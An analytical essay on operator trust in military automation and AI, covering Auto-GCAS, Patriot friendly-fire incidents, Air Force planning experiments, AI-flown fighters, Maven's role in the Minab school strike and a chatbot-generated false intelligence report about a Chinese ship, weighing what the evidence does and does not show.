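An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height each second, and the pull-up uses roughly another 210 metres. If the aircraft is 600 metres above flat ground, the recovery has to begin within (600 − 210) ÷ 125 = 3.1 seconds, less the time needed to roll upright and a safety margin. A pilot attacking a ground target may intend to pull up two seconds from now. If the automatic recovery system took over immediately, it would spoil the attack and give the pilot good reason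 to switch it off.

The designers therefore made doing no harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and preventing collisions their third. By July 2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. One was a student in Arizona who blacked out in a hard turn in 2016. The system pulled the aircraft out of the resulting dive.

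Interviews suggest that the late activation mattered for trust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not activating needlessly, on the recovery resembling what pilots would do themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately in the first year of the study. Saves increased trust, including among pilots who only heard about them. Pilots tended to blame faults on particular hardware, which may have limited the damage to their trust in the design. Pilots also remained somewhat sceptical of the system.

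Ho and colleagues noted that the symbols that warn pilots when an automatic recovery is near could change how they fly. For instance, a pilot might treat the symbols as a guide to how low it is safe to go. A survey by some of the same researchers, *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did but reported more potential for complacency.

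All of this evidence concerns trust that pilots reported in interviews. The interviews identify the events pilots thought important, but they do not measure how much one save raised trust or one needless activation lowered it. Reliance is also simpler here than in a building search, because pilots only have to leave the system on. It intervenes when the pilot is about to crash, so it does not need to fly better than an alert pilot, and few decision aids divide the work this clearly.

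### Patriot's friendly-fire shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system classified objects on radar and recommended or carried out launches, while its crew had to stop it from firing at the wrong ones. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. An American F-16 later fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar after the aircraft's instruments warned that the radar was tracking it. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

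The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shooting, published in 2004, found several causes. The software classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, and without the usual links to headquarters the crew had no wider picture of the airspace.

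The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry therefore provides direct evidence that training encouraged reliance. It does not show that this crew ignored contrary evidence, since almost all the information they had indicated a missile. An operator might reasonably have fired with a minute to decide, no reply to an identification request and a battery to protect.

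The F/A-18 case seems to have involved a different mistake. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes an order to bring the launchers from standby to ready while the system was set to fire automatically. On this account, the people involved misunderstood what the system would do once the launchers were ready, rather than accepting a recommendation to shoot down the aircraft.

In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force reported that Patriot had successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. It criticised the identification systems, poor information sharing and a largely automatic mode of operation that had trained crews to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control.

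As with the airport detector, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms could be false because real threats were rare. Suppose Patriot mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about 4 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, so 31% of its alarms would be false. If it mistook one in 1,000, 82% would be false. A crew trained to expect heavy missile attacks would trust the alarms far too much.

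John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that keeping a person in control is not enough. Crews also need the expertise to judge what the system is doing, and routine drills may not provide that expertise.

### AI and staff officers planning a battle

Planning is a better test of whether an AI outperforms its operators, because both can attempt the same problem. In 2025, the US Air Force ran the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in which software and military staff proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target.

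The first comparisons focused more on speed than quality. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that the software produced its options in about 8 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes for staff, but that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force said the software's error rate in the second experiment was similar to that of people.

The third experiment reported a large difference in quality.

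| Source of the plans | Time | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best software | Up to 90% faster | 97% |

On both measures, the best software clearly outperformed the staff. The comparison favors the software, though, because it uses the best of several tools but human results in general. A commander also needs only one viable plan, and if a staff wrote three, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86% of the time.

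Producing many plans also moves work to the person who chooses among them. In the second experiment, the software generated about 30 times as many options as the staff did. If the staff produced 3 options and the software 90, an officer spending one minute on each would need an hour and a half to read the software's list. The officer could let the software rank the options, but would then depend on its ranking as well as its plans.

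The most important outcome is how well the chosen plan works. The published results covered speed and viability, but not trust or how often officers recognised the 3% of plans that were unusable. Those plans would be the hardest to catch, as rare errors are with any very accurate aid. The results support using software to draft plans, but they cannot show whether officers with the software would choose better than the software alone.

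### AI-flown fighter aircraft

In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The simulation favoured the program because it provided the opponent's exact position, which real sensors would not, and allowed head-on attacks that pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI programs in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In September 2023, it flew close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots did not have to take over, and DARPA reported that the programs followed the safety rules. The flights showed that software that learns from experience could control a fighter safely in a demanding test. DARPA did not publish who won, so the flights did not show whether the software fought better than a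 pilot.

Published evidence about trust was scarce. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and afterwards told reporters that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. Flying in the aircraft is a stronger sign of trust than a questionnaire answer, but Kendall was one passenger and already supported the programme. The flight also tested manoeuvring, so it gave him no evidence of how well the software chose targets.

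Later tests brought AI closer to the role of a decision aid. In May and June 2025, Saab and Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter in which software handled long-range combat manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire. The final flight was against another real Gripen. The pilot still decided whether to shoot, but in a situation the software had created, which would make independent judgement harder than if the pilot had been flying.

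The Air Force's next step is the collaborative combat aircraft, a semiautonomous drone that flies with crewed fighters. Kendall said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to building operators' trust in it (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulations can expose pilots to far more failures than ordinary flying would, which would help calibrate their trust, provided the simulated drones fail in the same ways as the real ones. The study of 13 fighter pilots and simulated drone swarms is a small start on this work.

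### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Project Maven began as a computer vision programme for finding objects in camera footage, as the journalist Katrina Manson explained in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. It has since become the Maven Smart System, a Palantir command system that combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff select and manage targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's chatbot as one part of the much larger system at US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East.

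An early version of Maven made targeting faster but was much worse than soldiers at identifying a tank. In 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in an Army exercise correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software and less than 30% for the software in snow. One officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which reduced the average time for each target from 2 minutes to 45 seconds. Because these figures describe an early version, they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the system that US forces used in 2026.

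On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

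Central Command's investigation is the most important evidence, but the military had not released it by September. Interviews with service members began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which draws on CNN's reporting. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13. Accounts of the cause therefore rest on what unnamed officials told journalists.

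Bloomberg reported on June 26 that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that a supposed naval facility in Minab was a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official database for planning strikes, so the correction never reached commanders. These details come from a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which a forum user, E. Pluribus Unum (2026), reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. According to the summary, at least two databases that analysts used had no link to the official one.

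In September, Bloomberg reported a wider set of causes. The table separates them, using the summaries by Erfan and by Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*.

| Possible cause | What the reports describe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | An uncorrected record and outdated satellite images | Whether anyone saw newer images before the strike |
| System error | Maven worked from outdated information | Whether it also misjudged the information it had |
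| Human review | Staff cuts, including in the office that protects civilians, and overreliance on AI | Who checked this target, and what they saw |
| Time pressure | About 1,000 targets struck on the first day | How long anyone spent on this one |

The evidence for bad data is the strongest because it includes a specific error and an explanation of how it persisted. A person using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes further than the article's findings, in which AI is one of several contributing causes.

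The reported overreliance on AI has two possible explanations. Reviewers may have overtrusted Maven, believing it had already checked the intelligence. Or commanders may have had too few analysts and used software for work that had once taken people hours, regardless of how accurate they thought it was. Erfan's account of staff cuts makes the second explanation plausible, but there is no good basis for choosing between them without the full findings.

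A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but planners could have examined many of the targets before the war began. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, or roughly 21 people working for eight hours, which is a small effort for a campaign of this size. If nobody did these checks, time pressure on the first day would be only part of the reason.

Better calibrated trust in Maven might not have prevented the strike, since operators could not have told from Maven's average accuracy that this record was wrong. They would have needed the date of the last check, a recent image or the 2019 correction. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. This should help if Maven can consult newer or separate sources, but rereading the same database would only repeat the error.

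Evidence of deference is more direct for Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used early in the war in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, although it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some sources said they spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Such a check would miss nearly all cases of mistaken identity. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The evidence of deference comes from anonymous sources, but it does describe how people reviewed the recommendations.

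### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 18, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials determined that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

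The analyst worked at Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the error. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of the danger, and the operation did not go ahead.

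The fullest summary of CNN's account is in a small newsletter, *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), by Brittiney V. According to the newsletter, the chatbot combined public shipping data with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear, and the analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

If this is accurate, the second step may have mattered as much as the first. Readers know to ask where a chatbot's answer came from, but the same claim in the usual format looks like a trained analyst's work, so they could overtrust it even if they didn't trust AI at all. Each officer who passed it on may also have made it look better confirmed, although every copy depended on the same mistake.

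Unlike at Minab, the main failure here seems to have been a system error. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot for misidentifying the cargo, and none of the summaries mentions a false manifest. The analyst issued the report without catching the error, which was found when someone examined the evidence behind it. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. The war with Iran and the alarming claim could both have encouraged haste, but the published accounts do not include how much time the analyst or later readers had.

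Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias, while acknowledging that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. That uncertainty weakens the claim. It would be automation bias if the analyst disregarded signs that the answer was wrong or never looked for any, but not if the analyst checked the answer against sources that seemed to agree. The analyst clearly relied on a wrong answer, but it is not yet clear how unreasonable that was.

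Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from. A simple safeguard would be to require reports to state which claims came from a chatbot and which original documents support them. Reviewers could then check the manifest without judging the chatbot's general accuracy.

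### What officials and witnesses said in September 2026

Two days before the CNN report, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026). These warnings were expert opinion, not findings about a particular strike, but they are consistent with the Patriot inquiries, in which crews had the authority to stop a launch but little time or information to decide whether to do so.

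The Air Force was trying to increase its use of AI. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions could limit an agent to tasks on which it has a good record.

Some contractors want even less human supervision. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes weapons against drones, said that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds to respond. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that Hiatt expects people to supervise each decision at first and later to start the system and leave it to run. Hiatt sells such systems, and he presented no data on how operators use them. Still, his argument about speed has some force, because an operator who checks each target during a large drone attack may be too slow to protect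 anyone.

Auto GCAS shows that people can accept a system that acts without human approval. But it had a narrow task and years of testing, and a needless activation usually only interrupts a manoeuvre. A weapon that fires at the wrong aircraft does far more harm, as happened with Patriot, and the number of friendly aircraft nearby can change from day to day. The case for removing human approval is therefore stronger for small drones over an empty area than for unidentified aircraft in shared airspace.

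The Pentagon continued to expand its use of these systems. Keating reports that at the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. On November 2, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. For Minab, it would be most useful to know who reviewed the target, how long they had, and whether the display showed how old the intelligence was.
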